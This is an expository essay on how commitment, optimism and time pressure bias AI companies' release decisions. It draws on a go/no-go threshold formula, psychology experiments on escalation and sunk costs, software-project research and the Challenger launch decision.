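# How enthusiasm and time pressure affect AI developers' decisions to release a system

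## What a release decision is, and three ways it can go wrong

A release decision is an AI developer's choice to make a system available (a "go") or to hold it back (a "no-go"). The people who decide usually work for the company that built the system. This is sensible because nobody knows the system better, but many of them have spent months on it and face a launch date. Psychologists have run experiments since the 1970s on how invested effort and deadlines distort judgement, and investigators of spacecraft and aircraft accidents have found the same problem. AI companies faced it later, and some held systems back in the second half of 2026.

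### From a trained model to its users

Training produces a very large file of numbers, called the model's weights, which determine how the model responds to requests. Staff then test what the model can do, how it behaves and how easily someone could misuse it. They add safeguards, such as filters, monitoring or extra training to refuse dangerous requests, and test again. Eventually, a person or committee with the authority to approve the release decides whether to do so.

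OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for its model GPT-6 Astra shows this sequence fairly clearly. OpenAI judged that Astra had reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability, meaning that with the right tools and access it can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems, and ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. The company strengthened its protections against harmful cyber actions and then released the model.

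Developers widen access to a model in steps, starting with internal use by their own staff. This stage carries risks of its own, which outsiders easily overlook because no customer sees it. OpenAI tightened the isolation of Astra inside the company and encrypted its saved copies. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, proposed requiring developers to assess risks before internal deployment as well as before commercial release. The next step is limited access for selected customers. OpenAI gave businesses access to Astra first so that they could repair their own vulnerabilities, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). General release then opens a system to any customer or member of the public. Some developers go further and publish the weights.

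*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) places release options on a six-level scale: fully closed, gradual or staged access, hosted access, access through the cloud or an API (an interface that lets other companies' software send requests to the model), downloadable, and fully open. The last two are easy to confuse. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger et al., 2023) points out that people call a model "open-source" when anyone can download its weights, even if the developer withholds other components. A fully open model also comes with its source code, training data and documentation.

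How far a developer can reverse a release depends mostly on where the model's weights are. While the weights stay on its own computers, the developer can change the model or switch it off for everyone. OpenAI did this in April 2025 when it withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, days after releasing it. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) calls this kind of arrangement structured access: the developer offers the model through an interface that lets it enforce rules, monitor use and revoke permission. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) uses its title phrase for what a developer does when problems appear after release. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) lists the options: restricting particular users, capping how often they can use the model, removing a capability or feature, banning certain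 uses, and shutting the model down completely.

These powers have limits. A shutdown stops further use, but it does not undo what people have already done with the model's answers. It also hurts the company, which O'Brien and colleagues list as one reason a developer might hesitate. Once others have downloaded the weights, the developer cannot shut the model down, because the copies run on other people's machines. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) therefore suggests that developers who plan to publish weights first offer the model through an API, look for dangerous capabilities, and publish only if they are confident that the systemic risk is minimal.

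### A rule for deciding

A developer can err by releasing an unfit system or by holding back a fit one. The second error attracts less attention, but it deprives users of something useful, delays revenue and may let a competitor release first. When Anthropic put off training its next model by at least six weeks in late 2026, Amodei called the delay "substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. He also wrote of "costly delays" in launching models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

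Let p be the probability, on the evidence at hand, that the system is unfit. Let B be the loss from releasing an unfit system and D the loss from delaying a fit one, and count the two correct choices as costing nothing. Release then has an expected loss of pB, and holding back has an expected loss of (1 − p)D. Release is the better choice when

pB < (1 − p)D.

Multiplying out the right-hand side and collecting the terms in p gives p(B + D) < D, and so

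p < D/(D + B).

Medicine has an equivalent rule for deciding when to treat a patient. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) sets out the classic model of Pauker and Kassirer, in which a doctor should treat when the probability of disease exceeds 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating a sick patient and H is the net harm of treating a healthy one. If "treat" becomes "hold back", "diseased" becomes "unfit", and H becomes D, the formula is D/(D + B).

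Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that how sure we must be depends on how serious a mistake would be. We would want far more confidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Rudner rejected the reply that testers need only report the probability p and can leave the limit to management. He thought that reporting a probability already means accepting that the evidence for it is good enough. If he is right, a company can't entirely keep the stakes out of the estimate by having different people estimate p and set the limit, though the separation may still help.

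If D = 1 and B = 19, the limit is 5%. For a system with a true 12% chance of being unfit, the expected loss is 2.28 from releasing it and 0.88 from holding it back, so the company should hold it back. An enthusiastic team may weigh the evidence leniently because its members want a certain answer (motivated reasoning), or stick to a failing course because they chose it (escalation of commitment). If the team judges the 12% chance to be only 4%, it will release the system because its estimate is too low, even though it uses the correct limit.

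A team under time pressure can make the same mistake even if its estimate is accurate. Suppose its launch date is close and delay feels four times as bad as it is. With D = 4, the limit rises to 4/23, or about 17%, so a system at 12% passes.

A delay sometimes really does that much harm, and then releasing is correct. It is harder to decide whose losses to count. Djulbegovic and colleagues let a patient weigh the harms of treatment more or less heavily than the harms of disease, which seems fair, since both fall on the patient. An AI company bears most of the losses from its own delays, while much of the harm from an unfit system may fall on other people. If the company counts only a quarter of B, its limit is 1/(1 + 4.75), again about 17%, even if nobody is rushed or excited.

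| Who decides | Believed p | D | B | Limit | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A team with accurate figures | 12% | 1 | 19 | 5% | Hold back |
| An enthusiastic team | 4% | 1 | 19 | 5% | Release |
| A team under time pressure | 12% | 4 | 19 | 17% | Release |
| A company that feels a quarter of the harm | 12% | 1 | 4.75 | 17% | Release |

Time pressure also changes how much evidence a team gathers. Kohn (2009), in *Derivation of No Treat-Test and Test-Treat Probability Thresholds*, adds another test, with a loss of T, to the doctor's options. Suppose a test catches 90% of unfit systems, wrongly flags 10% of fit ones, and takes half as long as the delay itself, so that T = 0.5. For the system with a 12% chance of being unfit, the expected loss is 0.12 × 0.1 × 19, or 0.23, from unfit systems the test misses, and 0.88 × 0.1 × 1, or 0.09, from fit ones held back by mistake. Adding the loss from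 the test brings the total to about 0.82, slightly better than holding back untested (0.88) and much better than releasing at once (2.28). If every week of delay counts four times as much, the loss from the test rises to 2 and the total to 2.58, so immediate release, still at 2.28, looks best. The team then skips the test, even if it believes every number it was given about the risk.

Being able to reverse a release is a better reason to change the calculation. If a company gives the system to a few customers and can withdraw it within hours, B might be 4 instead of 19. That raises the limit to 20%, so the system, at 12%, may go to those customers. It is still not fit for general release unless the trial lowers p enough.

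Using the formula requires numbers for p, B and D. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, doubt that anyone can yet estimate these reliably for the most advanced systems. American aviation rules cap the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing at one in a billion per flight-hour. AI companies also necessarily accept some risk in each go/no-go decision, but they did not appear to have clear limits on how much. The paper recommends that companies set such limits but base their decisions mainly on capability thresholds, which are defined by what a model can do and are easier to test. The formula is therefore probably more useful for finding where a decision went wrong than for making one.

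### Three explanations of a bad "go"

When a company releases a system that it should have held back, the cause may be biased judgement, a knowing trade-off or missing information. In the first case, staff misjudge the evidence. In the second, they judge it well but release the system anyway, because they stand to lose more from delay than from the harm. In the third, they lack information that would have changed their minds. The three cases can look identical from outside the company.

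Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, found the same puzzle in cost forecasts. *Survival of the Un-fittest* (Flyvbjerg, 2013) sorts the explanations into technical (poor data and honest mistakes), psychological (optimism) and political-economic (promoters who distort the figures to win approval). His cost data cover 258 transport projects in 20 nations. Nine in ten cost more than forecast, rail projects cost 45% more on average, and forecasts did not improve over 70 years. He argues that honest mistakes should average out to about zero and shrink as methods improve. Optimism would explain why forecasts are usually too low, but he finds it unlikely that a whole profession would fail to learn for decades, and forecasters do not name optimism as a main cause when asked. He concludes that much of the error is deliberate.

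The argument is good against the technical explanation but weaker against optimism. People with an unconscious bias won't report it in an interview, as Flyvbjerg concedes, and a forecaster whose railway opens many years later may get little chance to learn from it. Selection can also cause overruns. If sponsors approve the projects with the most favorable estimates, those projects will overrun on average even when every forecaster is honest. Similarly, AI systems that pass because of lucky test results could perform worse after release than they did in testing.

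In *Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (2022), Flyvbjerg proposes that bias is mainly cognitive in small projects that get no attention from top management, and mainly political in big strategic ones, though cognitive bias is likely there too. If this pattern carries over from other industries, mainly political bias is a reasonable guess for a flagship AI model.

It matters which explanation is right because the remedies differ. Missing information calls for more tests, or for more time and different testers. Biased judgement calls for an outside view, either from people without a stake in the launch or from a comparison with how similar cases turned out. Neither remedy does much about a knowing trade-off. Flyvbjerg (2003), in *Delusions of Success*, observes that executives who fool themselves will want a better forecast, whereas those who falsify the figures have little incentive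 to accept one. Changing their decisions requires changing the consequences, for example through penalties or public accountability. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) is more hopeful about the outside view, and claims that forecasts based on the record of similar projects have overcome both delusion and deception. Presumably that works best where someone other than the project's promoter insists on the forecast.

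Fixing one fault can also make another worse. Koessler and colleagues favour setting risk limits in advance, partly because this prevents motivated reasoning about how much risk is acceptable, but they warn that such limits may reward artificially low risk estimates. A company that can no longer raise its limit to 17% can still argue its risk estimate down from 12% to 4%.

In practice the explanations overlap. A deadline that removes a week of testing leaves the team with missing information, and whoever set the deadline may have known that it would. Separating the explanations in a particular AI release requires finding out which test results the decision-makers had seen, what they wrote at the time and what they stood to lose from a delay. If a tester warned them before launch, for instance, it is much harder for them to blame missing information.

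### Good results from bad decisions

The result of a release is weaker evidence of whether the decision was right than people tend to think. If the limit is a 5% chance that a system is unfit, releasing one with a 12% chance is a mistake, even though it will turn out fine 88 times in 100. A company that made five such releases would have about a 53% chance of seeing all of them go well. A careful company that releases only when it honestly puts the chance at 4% will still have a failure about once in 25 releases.

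Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, showed that people find it hard to judge a decision separately from its outcome. In their first experiment, 20 undergraduates rated medical decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician decides on a bypass operation for a 55-year-old man with chest pain. The operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but it kills 8% of patients. The students rated the decision 0.85 on average when the man lived and −0.05 when he died. Of the eight students asked afterwards, seven said that outcomes should not count, but their ratings showed the bias too.

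The students may have suspected that the physician whose patient died had overlooked something. To rule this out, Baron and Hershey used gambles on a fair roulette wheel, where there was nothing to overlook. When a man chose an 80% chance of $300 over a certain $200, people rated him 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost, on a scale from −30 to 30. When a man took the certain $200 instead, they rated him 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won.

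The original study had only twenty students, but its finding has held up. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) registered their plan in advance and repeated the bypass case with 692 people online, each of whom saw only one ending. The gap in ratings between success and failure was 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations. This was larger than in the original, where the same students rated both endings and some remembered their earlier answers. The gap was still 0.64 among people who said outcomes should not count.

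Outcomes are still some evidence of how good a decision was. Baron and Hershey say that a judge who knows less than the decision-maker can reasonably infer something from a bad result, especially when the decision-maker has a motive to hide what he knew. Outsiders judging an AI company are often in that position, and a failed release gives them good reason to ask for the test results. They have much less evidence when a company holds a system back. A system with a 12% chance of being unfit would most likely have been fine, and the staff who wanted to launch it can go on believing that it would have been.

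## Experiments on commitment, optimism and deadlines, from 1976

*Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (Staw, 1976) describes an experiment in which business students put more money into a failing choice when they had made that choice themselves. Psychologists have since repeated the experiment with mixed results, and have run related ones on money already spent, wishful estimates and missed deadlines. Hardly any of their subjects built AI systems, but release committees are often in the position these experiments cover, judging a project that they chose, spent money on and promised by a certain date.

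### Staw's investment experiment

The 240 students each played an executive at a company with falling earnings. About half of them chose which of two divisions, consumer or industrial products, would get an extra $10 million for research and development. The rest learned that somebody else had chosen. Some students then read that, five years later, the chosen division had become profitable while the other kept losing money, and others read the reverse. All of them then chose how to split another $20 million between the two divisions.

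*Escalation Bias* (Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek, 1993) reports that students who had made the first funding choice themselves gave their division 64.8% of the new money (about $13 million) when it was failing and 46.0% (about $9 million) when it was doing well. The effect was weaker among students who had inherited that choice. The usual explanation of this escalation of commitment is that people invest more to show that they were right the first time.

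Other researchers have had trouble getting the same result. Armstrong and colleagues describe a 1980s study that repeated the condition in which the effect had been strongest, but its 96 subjects put only 46% into the failing division. In their own experiments, Armstrong and colleagues used the original case materials but changed the decision to one about advertising or product design. Across seven comparisons with 365 students, the average share works out at 54.1% for failing divisions and 55.2% for successful ones, so there was no escalation.

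Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, translated the original wording into Polish and tested 365 people. Participants gave more money to successful products, and it made no difference who had made the first choice. Only 11% split the money evenly, which suggests that most took the task seriously. Staw had asked the students who made the first choice to justify it briefly, but Białek and colleagues dropped this step because explaining a choice also helps people remember the facts behind it. If escalation comes from defending a choice, though, writing a justification may help cause it, and someone who leads a product at a company will have written many justifications before launch.

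The rest of the record is also mixed. In Martens and Orzen's *Escalating commitment to a failing course of action* (2021), which used the standard methods of experimental economics, subjects reacted differently to bad news when it came with a financial loss and they had made the first investment themselves. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), which was preregistered, found partial support for the original. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in a public database of replications, lists one mixed result and one failed replication, but omits the marketing experiments of 1993. Personal responsibility also seems less essential than people first thought. *Psychological antecedents of escalation behavior* (1996), a study of 257 undergraduates, found that responsibility and bad results both add to escalation, but that it can occur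 without them.

However, a 2012 meta-analysis of more than 160 studies found strong evidence that people escalate more when they have already spent more time or money. A meta-analysis can only pool reported results, and failed experiments often go unreported. Escalation probably does occur in some conditions, but the 19-point gap in the first experiment does not reliably indicate how large the effect is.

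Repeated bad news may also weaken commitment. Armstrong and colleagues cite two studies in which people escalated their commitment at first but stopped when the negative results continued. A team that has only one round of tests before its launch date may not see enough negative results to stop.

### Money already spent

A sunk cost is money, time or effort that can't be recovered. Decisions should depend only on future costs and benefits, so sunk costs should not affect them. Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, tested whether people ignore sunk costs. In one question, students imagined that they had bought a $100 ticket for a ski trip to Michigan and a $50 ticket for a trip to Wisconsin, which they expected to enjoy more. The trips turned out to be on the same weekend, and the students could not return either ticket. Of the 61 students, 33 chose the Michigan trip,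 even though they expected to enjoy it less.

They then tested this with real money. The first 60 people to buy season tickets at a university theatre were randomly charged the normal price of $15 or given a discount of $2 or $7. Over the first five plays, those who had paid full price used 4.11 tickets on average, compared with 3.32 in the $2 discount group and 3.29 in the $7 group. The difference disappeared over the next five plays. This evidence comes from ordinary life but is rather weak. Each group had fewer than 20 people, and price had no significant effect in the main analysis, only in planned comparisons that tested for a difference in one direction.

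One question asked students whether an airline should fund a plane that radar cannot detect. In one version, the airline has put $10 million into developing the plane and is 90% finished when a rival brings out a faster and cheaper one. Of 48 students, 41 would have spent the last 10% of the money. In the other version, the airline has spent nothing, and an employee suggests using $1 million to develop the plane. Only 10 of 60 students agreed. The versions also differ in how close the plane is to completion, so some students may simply have wanted to finish it. An AI team close to launch has both reasons to carry on, because it has already spent money and has little work left.

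Arkes and Blumer explain the pull of sunk costs with prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's model of how people weigh gains and losses. In this model, each further loss hurts less than the one before. They adapt an example from the economist Richard Thaler, in which two friends have tickets to a football game and a blizzard begins. One friend got his ticket free and the other paid p for his. Let L(x) be how much a loss of x hurts, and let the blizzard be as unpleasant as losing c. Suppose that the game is worth exactly L(c), so the friend with the free ticket does not mind whether he goes. If the friend who paid stays at home, he feels −L(p). If he goes, he feels L(c) − L(c + p). Because losses hurt less as they mount up, L(c + p) is smaller than L(c) + L(p), and so

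L(c) − L(c + p) > −L(p).

He therefore goes to the game. If L(x) = √x, c = 16 and p = 9, staying at home feels like −3 and going feels like 4 − 5 = −1. Both friends face the same game and the same blizzard, but only the one who paid prefers to go. A team that has spent a year and a large budget on a disappointing system is in a similar position, because one more loss may seem small to it compared with the chance of a successful launch.

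Some people deliberately exploit the reluctance to abandon a commitment. Arkes and Blumer quote a nuclear industry executive who wanted to start building new plants before opponents noticed, expecting that nobody would stop them once so much steel and concrete was in the ground. A manager who announces a launch date early, knowing that it will be embarrassing to withdraw, uses the same method.

Most of these choices were imaginary, but in *Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect*, Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell (2020) had people work to earn a lottery and then let them swap it for one that was plainly better. 23% kept the lottery they had earned. About a third of this came from the endowment effect, the tendency to value something more because one owns it. Results differ in other experiments. Białek and colleagues cite one in which the same people honoured sunk costs in hypothetical stories and did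 the reverse when they had to act.

### Wishful estimates and late theses

Spending money on a project may also make people more optimistic about it. When Arkes and Blumer asked new groups to estimate the plane's chance of financial success, those whose company had already invested said 41% on average, and the others said 34%. The experiment could not show whether the higher estimates led people to continue, or whether people who had decided to continue then convinced themselves that the odds were better. Either effect would make a release committee too optimistic about its own system.

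Ziva Kunda's review *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990) explains how this can happen to honest people. In her account, people who want a certain conclusion still try to be reasonable, and they accept it only if they can build a case that would persuade a neutral observer. But their wishes affect which memories they search and which standards of evidence they apply. In one of her experiments, people read an article that linked caffeine to a disease in women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found the article less convincing than women who consumed little, but men showed no such difference. If heavy caffeine consumers had known something that made the article implausible, the men among them should have doubted it too.

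In Kunda's account, wishful thinking also has limits. A team that wants to launch can't convince itself that the system is ready unless the evidence is open to interpretation. The team has less freedom to interpret a test result if it agrees what each possible result would mean before running the test.

People often make a related error with deadlines, the planning fallacy, in which they underestimate how long their own work will take even though they know that similar work ran late. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked psychology students who were finishing their theses when they expected to submit. The students predicted 34 days on average and took about 55. Even when asked to assume that everything would go as badly as it could, they predicted only 49 days. Fewer than a third finished by their predicted date.

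The researchers then asked other students to think aloud while they made predictions. These students talked mostly about their plans and seldom about how long similar work had taken them before. Recalling past projects did not help much by itself, but the bias went away when students had to explain how that experience applied to the current task. This is a small version of the outside view that Flyvbjerg recommends for large construction projects.

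A launch date can go wrong in the same way. Managers set the date assuming few problems, development takes longer than expected, and testers get whatever time is left. Testing can be cut short this way without anyone deciding to do it.

### Software projects and unreported bad news

Software companies had these problems long before AI companies did. In *Why Software Projects Escalate* (2000), Keil, Mann and Rai surveyed information systems auditors and concluded that 30% to 40% of software projects escalate to some degree. The auditors were looking back, so knowing the outcomes may have raised the figure.

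Executives can only stop a failing project if they know it is failing. Mark Keil and several co-authors have studied why staff keep quiet. Some fear being blamed, and some work for managers who treat people badly for reporting bad news. Others speak up, but nobody acts. Staff can also stop mentioning a fault because they have got used to it, which is part of what sociologists call normalisation of deviance. In *The Effects of Optimistic and Pessimistic Biasing on Software Project Status Reporting* (2007), Snow, Keil and Wallace surveyed project managers and found bias in about 60% of status reports. Optimistic bias was twice as likely as pessimistic bias.

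If each layer of management makes the news sound a little better than it is, the people at the top may judge fairly on the evidence they have and still release an unfit system. More tests would not help them much if the results reached them through the same managers.

In *Time Pressure in Software Engineering*, Kuutila and colleagues (2020) reviewed the research and found that developers under time pressure often get more done per hour, but the quality of the software tends to fall. A common cause of the pressure was a poor estimate of the work required. Managers notice extra output at once, but many faults appear only after release, so a manager could easily conclude that the deadline had only helped.

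### Developers who felt faster

People can also misjudge how quickly they work. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, ran a randomised trial in early 2025 with 16 experienced developers from major open-source projects. The developers supplied 246 tasks from their own to-do lists, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI tools on each one. Beforehand, they expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they thought it had cut it by 20%. In fact, tasks took 19% longer with AI (Bowley, 2026, *METR's developer productivity research*).

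The size of the slowdown was uncertain, and the technology blogger Dubach gives a confidence interval of 2% to 39% more time. Even a 2% slowdown was far from what the developers believed.

The slowdown found in METR's first trial is now out of date for AI tools. In August 2025, METR began a second experiment with newer tools and a larger group of developers, eventually 57, who worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimates that developers returning from the first trial took 18% less time when they could use AI, and that new recruits took 4% less. Both confidence intervals extend to 9% more time, so neither result rules out a slowdown.

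A more serious problem with the new figures is that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and some declined to take part for that reason. Dubach notes that between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. AI probably helps a lot with these tasks, so the experiment is likely to understate the benefit. METR's *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) calls the data an unreliable signal. METR thinks that the tools of late 2025 probably did speed developers up, but cannot say by how much, and is redesigning the study.

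The finding that developers misjudged their own speed is better supported than the slowdown itself. Nothing in the second experiment contradicts it, and METR still warns that developers who report very large speedups may be quite wrong. The first trial had only 16 developers, and it measured their speed, which is easier to check than whether a model is ready for release. But these were experts judging familiar work they had just done, and they got the direction of the effect wrong. Staff who have used a new model every day for months will have a strong impression of how good it is, but there's no obvious reason to trust that impression more than the developers' estimates of their own speed.

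### What reduces the effect

Simonson and Staw (1992), in *Deescalation Strategies*, compared several ways of getting people to respond to the evidence when a project is losing. It helped to make a bad outcome less threatening to the person responsible, and to set minimum targets and require a change of policy if the project missed them. People also did better when they expected others to judge them on how they had decided instead of on the result. A company could try all three without spending much, though the last is hard to promise sincerely because outcomes strongly affect how people judge a decision.

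In *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain*, Boulding, Morgan and Staelin (1997) had managers decide whether to keep a new product that was doing badly after launch, which is a closer parallel to a release decision. The managers tended to keep it. They were more willing to drop it if they had committed to a stopping rule beforehand or were new to the decision. AI companies' written thresholds are stopping rules of this sort, though a team can still meet them by arguing for a lower risk estimate.

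Evidence for bringing in new people also comes from real companies. Staw, Barsade and Koput (1997), in *Escalation at the Credit Window*, followed 132 Californian banks for nine years. After senior managers left, banks set aside more money against bad loans and wrote more of them off. This may be because the new managers had not approved the loans and could admit that they were bad. New managers also have a selfish reason to write off loans early, since their predecessors take the blame and their own later results look better. Banks in trouble may also replace their managers more often, and following the banks over time only partly accounts for this.

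A newcomer may also feel bound by the earlier commitment. Olivola (2018) ran eight experiments with a total of 6,076 people, some of them about time or money that somebody else had spent. For example, people were more willing to keep eating a bland cake when another person had put time and money into baking it. An executive who takes over a project may similarly feel that stopping it would waste colleagues' work. Someone with no ties to the team is probably a safer choice, although that person will need time to understand the system.

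Managers may also be right to think that stopping will hurt them. In *Staying the Course*, Dorison, Umphres and Lerner ran three preregistered experiments with 3,888 people. Observers rated decision-makers who escalated their commitment as more trustworthy, and entrusted them with 29% more money. If investors and staff react the same way, they will trust an executive less for cancelling a launch, even when cancelling is correct. A board could counter that by rewarding people who stop a project for good reasons.

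Many organisations also use a premortem, in which a team imagines that its project has failed and writes down why. The psychologist Gary Klein popularised it in the *Harvard Business Review* in 2007, citing research in which imagining that an event had already happened made people 30% better at identifying the reasons for it. The study behind this claim, *Back to the Future* by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington (1989), found only that people gave more reasons for an event, and more concrete ones, when they treated it as certain than when they treated it as possible. The researchers counted and classified the reasons, but did not test whether they were correct or led to better decisions.

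A premortem may still be worth an hour of a team's time. The purpose of the meeting is to raise bad news, so a tester can mention a worry without seeming disloyal. This explanation is a guess, though, and there is considerably better evidence for stopping rules and new decision-makers.

### Objections

A team that carries on after bad news may be right. Armstrong and colleagues point out that the students in the 1976 experiment had too little information to work out which division would earn more on the next dollar. A sensible person could have backed either. In one of their own experiments, 17 of 55 students complained that they had too little information to decide. Research also tends to lose money before it earns any, so five bad years need not mean that a sixth will be bad. The 1976 experiment showed that people who had made a choice acted differently from those who had not, but it could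 not show which of them were mistaken.

This objection doesn't apply to the experiment by Ronayne and colleagues, because nobody has a good financial reason to keep the worse of two lotteries. However, about three-quarters of their subjects switched, so only a minority seem to make such an obvious mistake.

Finishing a project can also make sense when most of the money has already been spent. Training a large model costs a great deal, while the last tests and the launch may cost much less, so a developer could reasonably release a model that it would not choose to build again. But this argument covers only the developer's own money. What the developer spent on training doesn't affect how likely the system is to be unfit or how much harm it would do to other people, so it is no reason to accept a higher risk.

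Critics also often object that many of the subjects were students, who had no career at stake and no knowledge of the business. Professionals might do better. In an experiment cited by Armstrong and colleagues, people from a single organisation did not escalate when they faced a familiar kind of decision. But professionals also have more to lose by admitting a mistake, and knowing the theory may not protect them. Arkes and Blumer found that students who had taken economics courses honoured sunk costs as much as other students did. The studies of banks and software projects suggest that escalation does occur at work, but neither assigned people at random, so they are better evidence that it happens than of what causes it.

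The last objection is that optimism gets hard things done. The economist Albert Hirschman argued in 1967 that people often underestimate how difficult a project will be, and that this can be lucky, because once they have started they find solutions they would never otherwise have looked for. Some valuable projects might never have begun if the forecast had been realistic. This is a good argument for having enthusiasts build AI systems, but a poor one for letting them decide when to release, because by then most of the building is over and a hopeful estimate does nothing to make the system safer.

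## Launch and approval decisions in spaceflight, aviation and medicine, 1986–2013

Most experiments on escalation put students in charge of imaginary companies. Accident investigators study real decisions, but only one case at a time, and they already know how it ended and can't rerun it. One of the best documented cases is NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger on 28 January 1986. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, and all seven people aboard died.

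### A fault that managers had learned to live with

Two solid-fuel boosters helped lift the shuttle. Each was made of several segments, and rubber O-rings sealed the joints between them to keep hot gas inside. Morton Thiokol, a company in Utah, built the boosters, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama managed the work.

The main source for what happened next is the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (June 1986). From December 1982, NASA classed the joint as a part with no backup whose failure could destroy the shuttle. In 1985, after engineers found that gas had got past a first O-ring and eroded the second, Marshall imposed a launch constraint, which should have stopped further flights until the problem was resolved. But Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project at Marshall, had the power to waive it and did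 so for six flights in a row.

Before each flight, the shuttle went through four levels of review, starting with the contractors and ending with senior officials at NASA headquarters. Challenger completed these reviews on 15 January. The paperwork was several inches thick and contained nothing about the O-rings. Arnold Aldrich and Jesse Moore, who headed the top two levels, did not know about the constraint or the waivers. Mulloy testified that he had told everyone, but the commission found that the records contradicted him.

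### The evening of 27 January

High winds forced NASA to postpone the launch by a day, and forecasters expected a very cold night. That afternoon Robert Ebeling, a manager at Thiokol, called a meeting of engineers. They insisted that the forecast temperature was far below any in their flight experience and below those for which the booster had qualified.

Thiokol raised the problem with Marshall in a teleconference at 5:45 p.m. Judson Lovingood, deputy manager of Marshall's shuttle office, thought the company was recommending a delay and suggested warning Aldrich. His superior, Stanley Reinartz, thought the company was only raising questions that needed an answer, and he decided not to tell Aldrich.

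A second teleconference began at 8:45. Roger Boisjoly, a seal specialist at Thiokol, explained that cold rubber would be slower to press into the gap, like pushing a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. His best evidence came from a flight in January 1985, when the O-rings had been at 53°F, the lowest temperature so far. Engineers had afterwards found black grease between the rings, a sign that hot gas had passed the first one. Somebody pointed out that this had also happened on a flight at 75°F. Boisjoly answered that the colder flight had left far more soot, but he could not quantify the danger. He had been trying since October to get data on how well the rings sprang back.

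Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, recommended against launching with the O-rings below 53°F. Joe Kilminster, who ran the company's booster programme, supported him. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy said he did not accept Thiokol's reasoning. He complained that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights without such a rule, and that the rule might ground the shuttle until April. He later doubted that anybody in Utah had heard that remark, but a Thiokol executive, asked about it afterwards, did not dispute it.

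Kilminster then asked for a five-minute break from the call, which lasted half an hour. Jerald Mason, Thiokol's senior manager at the meeting, said they had to make a management decision. An engineer, Arnold Thompson, sketched the joint again, and Boisjoly went through his photographs of the soot. Each stopped when he saw that he wasn't persuading the managers. Mason told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and four managers made the decision without polling the engineers.

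The managers did have technical reasons. In tests, O-rings had sealed even after staff cut large pieces out of them, so the managers calculated that the first ring could survive three times the worst erosion seen so far. If it failed anyway, they expected the second ring to hold. This last argument was weak because NASA had decided three years earlier not to count the second ring as a backup.

At about 11 p.m. Kilminster came back on the line and recommended launching. Reinartz asked whether anybody disagreed, and nobody answered. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at the launch site, kept arguing for a delay after the call, but NASA managers told him it was not his concern. Mulloy and Reinartz then telephoned Aldrich about the ships meant to recover the boosters from the sea, but did not mention the O-rings. The temperature at liftoff the next morning was 36°F, according to Columbia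 Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*.

### Proving that a launch is unsafe

Lund later tried to explain to the Rogers Commission why he had changed his mind. At every earlier review, Thiokol had needed to convince Marshall that its boosters were ready. This time his team had ended up trying to prove that the motor would fail, and it couldn't. He did not notice the reversal until days later. Boisjoly had felt the same pressure during the call. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, pointed out to Boisjoly that five of the joints on Challenger's last flight had held, so a proof that all of them would fail would have been wrong.

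The burden of proof matters most when evidence is scarce. Thiokol had almost no data on cold joints, which was a reason to wait if the company had to show that the launch was safe, but a reason to launch if engineers had to show that it was unsafe. A manager can therefore reverse a decision by shifting the burden of proof, without changing anyone's estimate of the risk.

The rule that a developer should release only when p < D/(D + B) shows how unreasonable the demand was. With seven lives and a spacecraft at stake, B was enormous. In the first teleconference, Thiokol had suggested waiting only until noon or the afternoon, so D looked small. Boisjoly should therefore have needed to show only that the probability of failure exceeded a very low limit.

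Mulloy was worried about a different D. A rule against flying below 53°F would apply to every later launch, so he weighed the danger against months of lost flights. That was a fair reason to question the rule but a much weaker reason to launch the next morning, since NASA could have waited for a warmer day and argued about the rule later.

Some of those present saw nothing unusual in the discussion. Hardy testified that anyone who wanted to speak could do so and that many earlier reviews had been similar. Boisjoly accepted that managers had the right to hear the engineers and then decide. But Hardy and the others at NASA had not heard what was said during the half-hour break. They knew that Thiokol had changed its recommendation but did not know that its engineers still objected.

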